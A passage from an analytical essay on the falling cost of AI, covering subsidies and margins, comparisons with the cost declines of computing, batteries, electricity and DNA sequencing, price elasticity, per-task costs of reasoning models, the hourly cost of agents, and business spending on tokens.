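A better estimate for chips would not change the unexplained factor of 2.8 either. The algorithmic figure is the open-weight price fall divided by the hardware figure, so a higher hardware figure means a lower algorithmic one. Their product stays at about 4.6, and 13 divided by 4.6 is still 2.8. To shrink the unexplained part, researchers would have to measure open-weight and proprietary models on the same benchmarks over the same years. Epoch AI's released data might allow this.

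### Whether investors are paying for the fall

Responding to Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr objected that investors' subsidies may explain part of the fall in price. If so, markups (the ratio of price to cost) must have shrunk, eventually to below 1.

Suppose a company charged twice its costs in 2023 and only half its costs three years later. That drastic change, from a healthy profit to a loss on every sale, would lower the price 4-fold relative to costs, or about 1.6-fold per year. Costs would still have to fall about 8-fold per year for the price to fall 13-fold per year.

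The available evidence suggests that margins rose rather than fell, at least at OpenAI. The Information reported that the company's compute margin, the share of revenue left after paying to run models for paying users, rose from about 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. This means revenue rose from about 1.5 to 3.3 times the cost of running those models. The margin is an average over all of OpenAI's products, so some could still have sold at a loss. It also excludes training and the cost of free users, so a company with a high compute margin can still lose a great deal overall.

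DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published figures for a single day in early 2025. Renting the chips it used would have cost $87,072, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Had it billed every token at the list price of its R1 model, it would have earned $562,027, about six and a half times as much. Its actual revenue was much lower because its app and website were free and it offered discounts at night. Still, the comparison shows that a very low list price could cover the cost of the chips several times over.

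Independent hosts such as DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI sell access to open-weight models that others trained. They have no model of their own to promote at a loss, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they often charged much less than the model's developer. Subsidies by OpenAI or Google can't directly explain the fall in open-weight prices. On a log scale, that fall is about 90% as large as the fall for all models on GPQA Diamond, and about 60% as large on OTIS Mock AIME.

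This evidence is imperfect because many hosts also have venture capital behind them and may sell below cost to win customers. But rivals can offer exactly the same model, so customers can leave as soon as a host raises its price, which makes prolonged losses a poor investment. Gundlach and colleagues also removed every model with a price of zero because they took those prices to be promotional offers.

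The objection is stronger for subscriptions. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, and the provider bears the cost of heavy use. Someone on a $200 plan who uses tokens that would cost $1,000 at list prices gets an 80% discount. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on its $200 plan because people used it more than expected. Light users of the same plan may pay more than list price without noticing, so the average discount can be much smaller than the discounts heavy users report.

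Epoch AI's calculation uses pay-per-token prices, so losses on subscriptions don't affect it. If investors became less patient, subscribers would probably notice first, through higher fees or tighter usage limits. A software company that buys tokens from competing hosts would face much less risk.

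## Comparison with electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing

Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a fixed benchmark score has fallen 4 times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing, 6 times as fast as that of computing, 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries and 54 times as fast as that of electricity. In the title of their summary, they claim more broadly that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

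All four numbers are ratios of log rates, like the battery figure worked out earlier. Dividing AI's log rate of 2.54 by each ratio gives the log rate of the corresponding older technology.

| | AI's log rate as a multiple | Log rate | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | | 2.54 | 92% | 3.3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% | 1.1 years |
| Computing | 6 | 0.42 | 35% | 1.6 years |
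| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% | 4.9 years |
| Electricity | 54 | 0.047 | 4.6% | 15 years |

The data on computing also fit this reading. TechSpot reports that the cost of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions over roughly 60 years from 1940, with data ending in 2001. Over 61 years, a 200-billion-fold fall gives a log rate of 0.43 per year, and a 500-billion-fold fall gives 0.44. AI's log rate is about six times either figure. Dividing AI's yearly multiple by computing's would instead give about eight.

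### What each series prices

Electricity has the simplest unit, the kilowatt-hour. Its price fell about 110-fold over the century to 1973, the period Roodman and Bye use, which is a log rate of 0.047 per year. The oil crisis that began in 1973 made fuel much more expensive, so a series that continued through the 1970s would probably show a slower average fall. The early end date therefore makes the gap between AI and electricity look smaller, if anything. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the investment firm BOND, made a similar comparison a year before Roodman and Bye. It set the price of a 75-word ChatGPT reply beside those of electric power and computer memory, with electricity costs from Richard Hirsh's 1989 history of American utilities.

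The best-known long record of computing costs comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who published a version in 2001, the year Epoch AI's data end. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, explain how he priced a calculation. He converted each machine's speed into standard operations per second, then spread the cost of owning the machine over its working hours, assuming 10% yearly interest, 10% yearly depreciation and 2,000 hours of use per year. On those assumptions, a $1,000 computer costs $200 per year, or 10 cents per hour. If it performs a billion standard operations per second, 10 cents buys 3.6 trillion of them.

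Battery prices are given per kilowatt-hour of storage and differ between cells and vehicle packs, which combine many cells with a casing and electronics. *Ode to relentless engineering* (Duraisamy, 2026) reports that lithium-ion cells cost thousands of dollars per kilowatt-hour in the early 1990s and less than $100 by 2024. The price of electric vehicle packs fell about 90% between 2008 and 2023, a log rate of 0.15 per year. The two series cover different years, but their rates of decline are close.

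The standard record of DNA sequencing costs comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) and starts in 2001. It gives the cost of producing enough sequence for one human genome of about three billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. For the older machines, the institute counted only bases with an error probability of 1% or less. The cost excludes project management, computer equipment and most of the analysis. Epoch AI's figure excludes the cost of checking a model's answers, so both figures cover only one step in a longer job.

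### Moore's law and the price of a calculation

Writers often compare AI with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is a log rate of 0.35 per year, about a seventh of AI's. But Moore's law doesn't measure price, and a chip with twice as many transistors at twice the price may not make a calculation any cheaper. Computing was also getting cheaper in the 1940s, before integrated circuits existed.

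In Epoch AI's chip data, performance has grown faster than performance per dollar. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100, released in 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Over nine years, performance per dollar grew at a log rate of 0.40 per year, compared with 0.59 for performance alone.

Performance can also lag behind the transistor count. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so chipmakers could add more of them and run them faster without overheating the chip. After that, clock speeds stalled, and designers added more processing cores instead. Extra cores speed up work that can be divided into parts, but do little for work that must run in sequence.

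Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with release prices and scores on SPEC, a standard set of speed tests based on real programs. They report rates in base-10 logarithms, which look 2.3 times smaller than the natural logarithms used here. Converted to ordinary percentages, the cost of computing fell as follows:

| Period | General-purpose processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
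| 2000–2005 | 36% per year | |
| 2005–2015 | 19% per year | 28% per year (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% per year | 17% per year |

Ending the computing series in 2001 therefore leaves out its slow years. Adding Coyle and Hampton's rates through 2022 would lower computing's average log rate from 0.42 to between 0.37 and 0.39, depending on how much weight graphics processors get. AI costs would then be falling 6.5 to 7 times as fast as computing costs.

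Newer data also show transistor counts falling behind Moore's law. On November 17, 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a public database of processors. Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began collecting the data about five years earlier and later worked with Neil Thompson of MIT (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plots transistors per general-purpose processor from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

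His chart shows the average for each year's chips, so it also depends on which products companies chose to release. It doesn't cover the graphics processors that run most AI models. Still, AI prices dropped steeply while Moore's law was slowing, so the drop can't simply be a continuation of Moore's law.

### The fastest three years on record

The averages for older technologies span several decades and include slow years, while AI's cost has been measured well for only three years. A fairer comparison uses the fastest three-year stretch in each older record. Falling 47% per quarter, the cost of a fixed level of AI performance dropped about 2,000-fold in three years.

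Batteries and electricity can't match that. If the entire 100-fold fall in battery prices had happened in three years, its log rate would have been only 1.5. For electricity, a century's price decline in three years would give about 1.6. Either price could have fallen faster for a time only if it had first risen sharply and then fallen by even more, and neither is known to have done so.

DNA sequencing comes much closer. Khan (2011), in *Thoughts on the $1,000 genome, circa 2007*, quotes the institute's figures of $8.9 million per genome in July 2007 and $10,500 in July 2011. The cost fell 850-fold in four years, a log rate of 1.69 per year. The rate over the fastest three years was presumably at least that high, but it can't have been much above 2.25, the rate if the whole fall had happened in three years.

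| | Log rate over the whole record | Log rate over the fastest three years |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2.54 | 2.54 (the only three years) |
| DNA sequencing | 0.64 | About 1.7 to 2.25 |
| Computing | 0.42 | About 0.6 since 2000, possibly higher in the 1940s |
| Lithium batteries | 0.14 | At most 1.5 |
| Electricity | 0.047 | At most 1.6 |

On this test, the cost of AI fell only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast as the cost of sequencing, instead of 4 times. The gap also depends on the benchmark. For game puzzles, where costs fell slowest among Epoch AI's subjects, the log rate was 2.0 to 2.25, which sequencing may have matched. Over a single year, the cost of sequencing may have fallen faster than AI's average, because much of the sequencing drop probably came soon after January 2008, when the institute's figures switched to a new generation of machines. The timing of that switch probably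 made the drop look more sudden than the machines' improvement was.

The computing entry is the least certain. Computing's fastest measured pace since 2000 was a log rate of 0.60, on one of the four SPEC scores between 2000 and 2005. That is a five-year average, but matching AI's pace would require a 2,000-fold fall in three years, and nothing in the modern data comes near that. A fall that fast is harder to rule out in the 1940s because electronic machines were replacing mechanical ones. There were so few machines then that the rate over any three years depends heavily on which two an analyst compares.

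Records can also miss the steepest part of a decline. BOND warns that "year 0" on its chart is the first year with data, which may be well after the technology was introduced. If the price of electricity or early computers fell fastest before anyone kept track, this kind of test can't show it.

Sequencing also shows that a cost decline can slow after a fast stretch. Suppose its record runs for 21 years at an average log rate of 0.64 per year. The four years from 2007 then account for half of the total log decline, and in the other 17 years the cost fell at a log rate of only about 0.39 per year, or by roughly a third each year. If AI slowed to that pace now, its average log rate over 21 years would be about 0.70, only slightly above sequencing's. The fourfold ratio therefore compares AI's fast years with sequencing's fast and slow years together.

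However, Roodman and Bye's coarser evidence suggests that AI has been getting cheaper at this rate since late 2021. If so, its cost has fallen more than 100,000-fold in almost five years, far more than the cost of DNA sequencing fell in its best four years.

### Benchmark scores and kilowatt-hours

Benchmark scores don't measure a fixed quantity the way kilowatt-hours do. A kilowatt-hour bought in 1973 did the same work as one bought in 1900, and two did twice as much. But a model that scores 80% on a benchmark isn't twice as useful as one that scores 40%, and two models with the same score may differ on everything outside the test. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to how AI's price compares with the prices of other technologies. 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese article about the report, also relays Epoch AI's warning that three years of data is too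 little to pin down every trend.

Epoch AI avoids part of the problem by holding the score fixed. It only has to check whether a cheaper model also reaches the required score, without deciding how much better 80% is than 40%. Zhu's index does depend on the size of such differences, which is why it changed so much when he dropped the suspect benchmarks. But Epoch AI's fixed score is still a poor unit if newer models reach it with less general ability than older ones had.

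Benchmarks would have to overstate the fall in cost by a factor of 6.7 every year, or about 300 over three years, for AI's true log rate to be as low as sequencing's long-run average of 0.64. An error that large seems unlikely across five different benchmarks. Overstatement by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 per year would be enough to bring AI down to sequencing's rate in its fastest three years, and training for the tests could plausibly cause that.

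The older units are imperfect too. The price per kilowatt-hour ignores that a modern battery may last longer or weigh less than an old one with the same capacity. The measured cost of computing also depends on the benchmark. Coyle and Hampton found that between 2015 and 2022 it fell 11% per year on a SPEC score for the volume of whole-number work a system can handle, but rose 15% per year on another for the speed of a single task with decimal numbers. Unlike the scores of AI models on an exam, however, scores on a SPEC test differ only in how fast machines do the same work.

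### Cheaper chips inside cheaper AI

AI runs on computers, so part of the fall in its price comes from cheaper computing. AI chips' performance per dollar has recently improved by 49% a year, a log rate of 0.40, which is very close to the 0.42 that computing averaged between 1940 and 2001. Without this improvement, AI's log rate would be about 2.14.

So the sixfold ratio compares the whole fall in AI's cost with one part of it, the part due to cheaper computing. About one-sixth of the fall is roughly what we would expect from the history of computing. The rest, apart from changes in profit margins, has to be compared with earlier progress in software.

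Koomey points to work by Leiserson and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that much of the future improvement in computing would come from software and algorithms. Optimization solvers, programs that find the best schedule or production plan, are a good precedent. The mathematician Martin Grötschel gave the example of a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. He attributed this 43-million-fold speedup to processors that were about 1,000 times faster and algorithms that were about 43,000 times faster.

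| | Log rate in total | Log rate without better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning problem, 1988–2003 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| AI at a fixed score, 2023–2026 | 2.54 | 2.14 |

AI's pace is still about twice the solver's in total and three times the solver's without hardware. But the solver's total pace was almost twice the long-run average for DNA sequencing, the fastest of Epoch AI's four reference technologies, and it lasted 15 years. The solver's performance is also better defined, because the old and new versions had to find the best answer to the same problem. However, the example measures time rather than price, and it is a single problem that became famous because the gain was so large. Solvers improved much less on some other problems.

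This precedent also shows how much "any" in Roodman and Bye's title depends on the choice of technologies. Their summary ends with the narrower claim that AI's pace is "unmatched by any of our reference technologies". J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond assembled the data behind Our World in Data's *costs of 66 different technologies over time* (2025), which include solar panels, nuclear power and DNA sequencing. Applying the three-year test to all 66 would show whether Epoch AI's four leave out a technology that comes close to AI's pace.

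### The lowest price and the typical price

Epoch AI tracks the lowest price among many models and settings, while most of the older series are closer to a typical price. A household in 1930 usually had one electricity supplier, so the average price and the lowest available price were about the same. In AI the two differ widely, and indices that cover the whole market fall more slowly than Epoch AI's series. The table divides several AI rates of price decline by the long-run rates for the older technologies.

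| AI measure | Log rate | Sequencing | Computing | Batteries | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's lowest cost of a fixed score | 2.54 | 4 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Zhang and colleagues' index, weighted by use | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 26 |
| OECD index for text models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 5 | 15 |
| Zhu's hedonic index | 0.51 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 11 |

On all four measures, the cost of fixed AI performance fell much faster than the cost of batteries or electricity. On Zhu's index, it fell only slightly faster than the cost of computing and no faster than the cost of DNA sequencing.

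Of the older series, computing is the fairest comparison for Epoch AI's measure. Nordhaus priced computer performance directly. He rejected hedonic regression because, he argued, the features that make a computer fast change over time. Official computing statistics show slower price declines than such measures do. Between 2000 and 2005, the US producer price index for chips fell about 6% per year, while Coyle and Hampton's measure fell 36%. Comparing a slow-falling AI index with Nordhaus's fast-falling series would therefore understate how much faster AI prices have fallen.

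Between 2023 and 2026, the lowest cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell further than the price of batteries or electricity did in any three years on record, and probably somewhat further than the cost of DNA sequencing did in its three years of steepest decline. It also fell much faster than the cost of computing did at any time since 2000. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that AI, as most customers buy it, is getting cheaper faster than any technology before it.

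## Measured bills and spending while fixed performance gets cheaper

A customer's bill is price times quantity, so cheaper AI lowers the bill only if use grows more slowly than the price falls. Most customers don't keep their use constant. They ask more questions, switch to better models, choose longer reasoning and give whole jobs to agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

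### How cheaper units can produce a bigger bill

Suppose a firm pays 10 cents for each question it asks a model, and the cost of the same answers falls 13-fold in a year, Epoch AI's average. In response, the firm asks four times as many questions and gives an agent 2,000 longer jobs a month.

| | Jobs per month | Cost of each | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, questions | 100,000 | 10 cents | $10,000 |
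| Year 2, questions | 400,000 | 0.77 cents | $3,077 |
| Year 2, agent jobs | 2,000 | $6 | $12,000 |
| Year 2, total | | | $15,077 |

The original 100,000 questions would now cost $769. The bill has still risen by half, because one agent job costs as much as 780 questions. Measured in questions, the firm's use has grown 19.6-fold while the price per question has fallen 13-fold, and 19.6 divided by 13 is about 1.5.

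At the old prices, the agent jobs would have cost $78 each, or $156,000 a month, assuming any model could have done them. The firm probably would not have bought them, so part of the increase in its bill results from the fall in prices.

### Price elasticity and the Jevons effect

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. Ordinary percentages work badly for a 13-fold change, so logarithms are better (leaving off the minus sign):

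elasticity = ln(growth in use) / ln(fall in price)

| Elasticity | Growth in use after a 13-fold price fall | New bill, if the old one was $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | $28 |
| 1 | 13-fold | $100 |
| 1.16 (the firm above) | 19.6-fold | $151 |
| 1.5 | 47-fold | $361 |

The Jevons effect occurs when each unit of output needs less of a resource, yet total use of the resource rises. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. In AI, computing power is a closer equivalent of coal than spending is, although writers often apply the term to rising spending.

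A customer's total computing use and spending can move in opposite directions. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.5 in the 13-fold fall in price. If providers' markups haven't changed, each task now needs about 8.7 times less computing. A customer whose use grows tenfold then needs 15% more computing but pays 23% less.

Rising spending alone is weak evidence for elastic demand or the Jevons effect. The firm in the example may have bought agent jobs because models got better, not because they got cheaper. To estimate elasticity, a researcher needs a price change on a model that otherwise stayed the same, such as OpenAI's cut of about 80% to GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026. After that cut, Luna's use would have had to grow about fivefold to bring in the same revenue. The researcher would also have to compare Luna with a similar model whose price didn't change, and subtract any use that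 customers moved to Luna from other models. Testing for the Jevons effect also requires data on the computing used per task and in total, and few providers publish either figure.

### What the same work costs on different models

Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower list price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost more in total across their nine sets of tasks, $643 against $527. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the list price of Gemini 3.1 Pro and cost $768 against $1,169.

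Totals like these depend heavily on the mix of work. Gemini 3 Flash was cheaper than GPT-5.2 on five of the nine sets. Its total was higher mainly because of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 3,000 questions, where it cost $219 and GPT-5.2 cost $35. Without that test, Gemini 3 Flash would have been 14% cheaper overall.

To test whether hidden reasoning caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill as if that reasoning were free. Among 28 pairs of models, the average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8. This is consistent with *The Reasoning Tax*, which found that hidden reasoning made up 94.7% of spending on generated tokens in the median run.

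In their most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, but they had left Haiku's extended reasoning switched off. A fairer example is the 6.2-fold cost gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on the same test.

In May 2026, Chen and colleagues extended the study to 12 sets of tasks, including agent tasks, and the share of reversals rose to 32%. If the original nine sets still produced about 55 reversals, more than 60% of the comparisons on the three new sets were reversed. This estimate is rough because they also replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. But an agent's cost also depends on how many steps it takes, and one model may take ten times as many as another to do the same job.

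Newer models show the same pattern. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work, has 1,378 items, and these were the costs of running all of them on five inexpensive models:

| Model | List price per million output tokens | Hidden reasoning tokens per item | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 751 | $0.69 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.50 | 1,460 | $1.30 |
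| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | 482 | $1.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.20 | 4,903 | $8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $2.50 | 0 | $0.73 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had five times the output price of GLM-5.3 Flash but cost only a little over half as much to run. The running costs of the two models priced at $1.20 differed sevenfold. These costs don't reflect how well each model did, and a model that skips reasoning may get more items wrong.

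*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) included the cost of wrong answers. In July 2026, Moon gave three models the 30 problems from that year's AIME mathematics competition and divided each model's total cost by its number of correct answers. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 problems at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Fable cost $5.78 more in total for two additional correct answers, or $2.89 each. With only 30 problems, the difference in accuracy could be luck.

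One of Fable's answers cost $1.99, almost a third of its bill for the whole exam. The third model, Claude Sonnet 5, cost 15% more per call when Moon set reasoning effort to high than when he left the setting blank, even though Anthropic's documentation gives high as the default. He found no clear gain in accuracy.

The cost of a single request is hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues repeated the same questions six times, the most expensive run used on average 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the cheapest. Over thousands of requests a month, these differences mostly cancel out, so a firm can predict its bill fairly well from a sample of its own work, as long as the kind of work stays the same.

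None of these measurements follows one task over several years. Zhu tried to do this, but did not establish whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen.

### Ord's argument about the hourly cost of agents

METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon of the best models has grown exponentially. In December 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that almost nobody was tracking the cost of this progress. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, proposed an hourly rate for agents:

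hourly cost = cost of attempting a task at the model's horizon / length of the horizon

If the horizon triples and the cost of an attempt also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents become less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

Ord read the costs off a METR chart that showed how each model's horizon lengthened as spending rose. At first, a little extra spending lengthens the horizon a lot, but the gains shrink until more spending adds almost nothing. He called the point with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

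These are his figures, all for models from 2025:

| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He concluded that unsustainable growth in spending accounted for part of METR's trend, and that the practical use of agents would fall further and further behind that trend.

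The cost per success is even higher, because a model at its horizon fails half the time. A 1.5-hour task at $350 per hour costs $525 per attempt. If the customer can detect failures for free and try again, each finished task costs $1,050 on average, while a person would charge $180.

Ord had described a more extreme case in an interview recorded in May 2025, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*. OpenAI had a preview version of o3 make 1,024 separate attempts at each of a set of visual puzzles and choose the most common answer, at a cost of more than $1,000 per puzzle. Ord's ten-year-old could solve the puzzles in minutes.

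The hourly figures are uncertain, as Ord partly acknowledged. METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of the older o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. If o3's true cost were four times lower, it would be about $88 per hour at its limit, less than an engineer. He also hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date, so his evidence is a correlation among a few models rather than a trend over time.

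His method probably overstates the rates too. The chart relates a model's horizon to the most it may spend on any one task. That limit has to cover the longest tasks the model completes, which are longer than its horizon and help to lengthen it. Dividing the limit by the horizon therefore gives a higher rate than the model needs for a typical task as long as the horizon.

### Replies from Greenblatt and Denain

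Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a task can cost more either because the agent is doing a bigger job or because it spends more relative to what a person would charge for the same job.

Suppose an agent spends $2 on a job that takes an engineer one hour, and its successor spends $16 on a job that takes eight hours. The agent's cost per task has grown eightfold, but so has the engineer's. If the engineer earns $120 per hour, the agent still costs less than 2% as much, so progress of this kind can continue without making agents uneconomic. If the successor spent $160 instead, its share of the human cost would have risen tenfold, and that trend could not continue for long before agents cost more than engineers.

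Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from AI doing bigger jobs at a similar fraction of what humans would cost. He illustrated the argument with invented data, so it helps frame the question but is not evidence against Ord's hourly rates. Those rates already divide the cost of a task by its length. If Ord's estimates were accurate, rising hourly costs would be the kind of growth that Greenblatt agrees cannot last.

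Jean-Stanislas Denain, in Epoch AI's essay on the inference burden, objected that Ord considered only models that were among the best when they came out. Comparing such models can't show how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million.

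That is 8.6 times fewer tokens in eight months. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. Denain's example is also a mathematics test, not the kind of long software job Ord had in mind.

Ord and Denain can both be right, because the newest abilities can get more expensive while last year's get cheaper. A customer may therefore have to wait before a new ability is worth buying. Ord's figure of $350 per hour for o3 would fall to an engineer's $120 after five months at Epoch AI's average rate of 13-fold per year, or after eight months at Denain's fivefold rate. Including the cost of failed attempts would lengthen the wait to between 8 and 13 months.

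This assumes that agents' work gets cheaper as fast as exam answers do, which nobody has established. If it does, the lag Ord predicted is real but lasts about a year instead of growing without limit. A customer who always insists on the newest capabilities would never benefit from the falling prices.

### Spending per employee

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and pays bills for US businesses, can see what its customers spend on AI. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* used data from more than 70,000 businesses:

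| Firms, by AI spending per employee | Per employee per month | Per employee per year |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,449 | $89,400 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $7,300 |
| Median | $11.38 | $137 |

The median firm spends roughly enough on AI to buy each employee one chatbot subscription. The top firms spend about 650 times as much per employee, which is still less than half of a typical engineer's salary.

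A survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026) gives similar results for ordinary firms. More than half expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee, up 74% from 2025. Ramp's top tenth spends more than the survey's, probably because Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology, as SemiAnalysis noted.

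Spending on tokens alone is just as uneven. Among businesses that buy them, the median paid $2,246 per month and the average was $140,842, according to Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026). The average is 63 times the median, so a few very large buyers account for most of the total and largely determine whether it rises or falls.

Meta, one of those buyers, was using 70 trillion tokens a month in February 2026, SemiAnalysis reported. At $1.15 per million, the average price Ramp's customers paid in March, that would cost about $80 million a month, though Meta's actual price isn't public. SemiAnalysis estimated that Meta accounted for only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business.

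A single developer can also run up a large bill. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw, ran 100 coding agents continuously for 30 days. This cost between $300,000 and $1.3 million, depending on how fast they worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. Each agent cost between $4 and $18 an hour, far less than an engineer's hourly pay, but the total was high because 100 of them ran 24 hours a day.

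AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices customers pay. The top tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000 a day, about as much as Ramp's top firms spend per employee in a month. OpenAI estimated that its agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organization.

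Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced 99.8% of the output tokens that the company's staff generated each week. The dollar amounts overstate what this usage costs OpenAI, which doesn't pay its own markup. If the 70% compute margin reported for October 2025 still held, tokens priced at $600 would cost OpenAI about $180 to produce.

Heavy AI use doesn't by itself show that the money was well spent. OpenAI studied its business customers and found no significant link between tokens per employee and revenue per employee, Fortune (2026) reported. But the revenue figures dated from before the employees began using ChatGPT, so the study shows that richer firms were not heavier users but leaves open whether AI later raised their revenue.

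### Total spending and the price cuts of 2026

Spending per user and total spending can move in opposite directions. If 100 people spend $100 each and another 100 join who spend $20 each, the total rises from $10,000 to $12,000 while the average falls from $100 to $60. This matters when adoption is growing quickly. Stewart reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, and put the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion a year. Both would be compatible with a fall in spending per user.

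Ramp also tracks the effective price of tokens, which is what businesses paid divided by the tokens they used. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, it fell 41% between March and early September 2026, from $1.15 per million, the year's peak, to $0.68. At Epoch AI's average rate, it would have fallen 72% over two quarters. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, the average price paid has fallen only about 17% per year.

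The effective price depends on which models people choose as well as on price lists. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that Anthropic's effective price jumped when it launched Fable 5, and OpenAI's when it launched GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers paid more per token because they had moved to better models. But in August, the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45% as some firms made cheaper models the default for their staff.

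Elasticity can be roughly estimated from the same month's data. From August 1 to early September, the effective price fell 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic. Spending per employee at Ramp's top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 a month. If the price these firms paid fell by between 22% and 38%, they used 16% to 46% more tokens per employee. That implies an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.8, which is low enough that price cuts reduce total spending.

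One month of data is weak evidence. Ramp noted that many engineers take August off. It had also just raised its estimate for July from about $7,400 to $8,000. Without that revision, August's drop would have been under 3% and the elasticity about 0.9. Some of the fall in the effective price came from customers choosing cheaper models, which is a response to prices rather than a price cut.

Over a longer period, use seems to have kept pace with falling prices. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October to a new peak, and that the top 1% of firms also spent more. If token spending moved with the total and prices stayed near September's level, businesses were using at least 1.7 times as many tokens as in March, enough to offset the 41% fall in price. Better models and new customers contributed to that growth, so it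 doesn't prove that elasticity is above 1.

But growth was much slower than before. A rise of 1.65% per month compounds to 22% per year. Earlier in 2026, the top 1% of firms had increased their spending per employee by 14.1% in a single month. Some of that earlier growth had little to do with price. In the spring, as Roytburg described, companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year. Amazon and Meta closed their rankings in May.

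Many business customers don't pay by the token, because the AI comes inside other software at a fixed fee per user. A fall in token prices doesn't change their bills until the vendor changes its fee. Fixed fees are becoming less common. Products billed by use made up 36% of spending on such built-in AI, up from 24% a year earlier, according to Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026).

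### Retries, checking and human sign-off

Benchmarks count only the cost of a model's tokens, but a business also pays for what happens when an answer is wrong. tianpan.co's *Reasoning-Model Arbitrage* (2026), an essay for software engineers, points out that most companies add up token costs per call instead of per solved request. If a cheap model fails twice and the request then goes to a stronger model, the company has paid for three calls to get one answer, but its records show them separately.

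Staff handle the requests that no model solves. At a million requests a day, a 5% failure rate leaves them 50,000 cases a day. The example below uses that rate for a cheap model, and its other numbers are invented.

| | Cheap model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per request | 0.1 cents | 1 cent |
| Model bill per day | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Failures per day | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Staff time, at $2 per failure | $100,000 | $40,000 |
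| Total per day | $101,000 | $50,000 |

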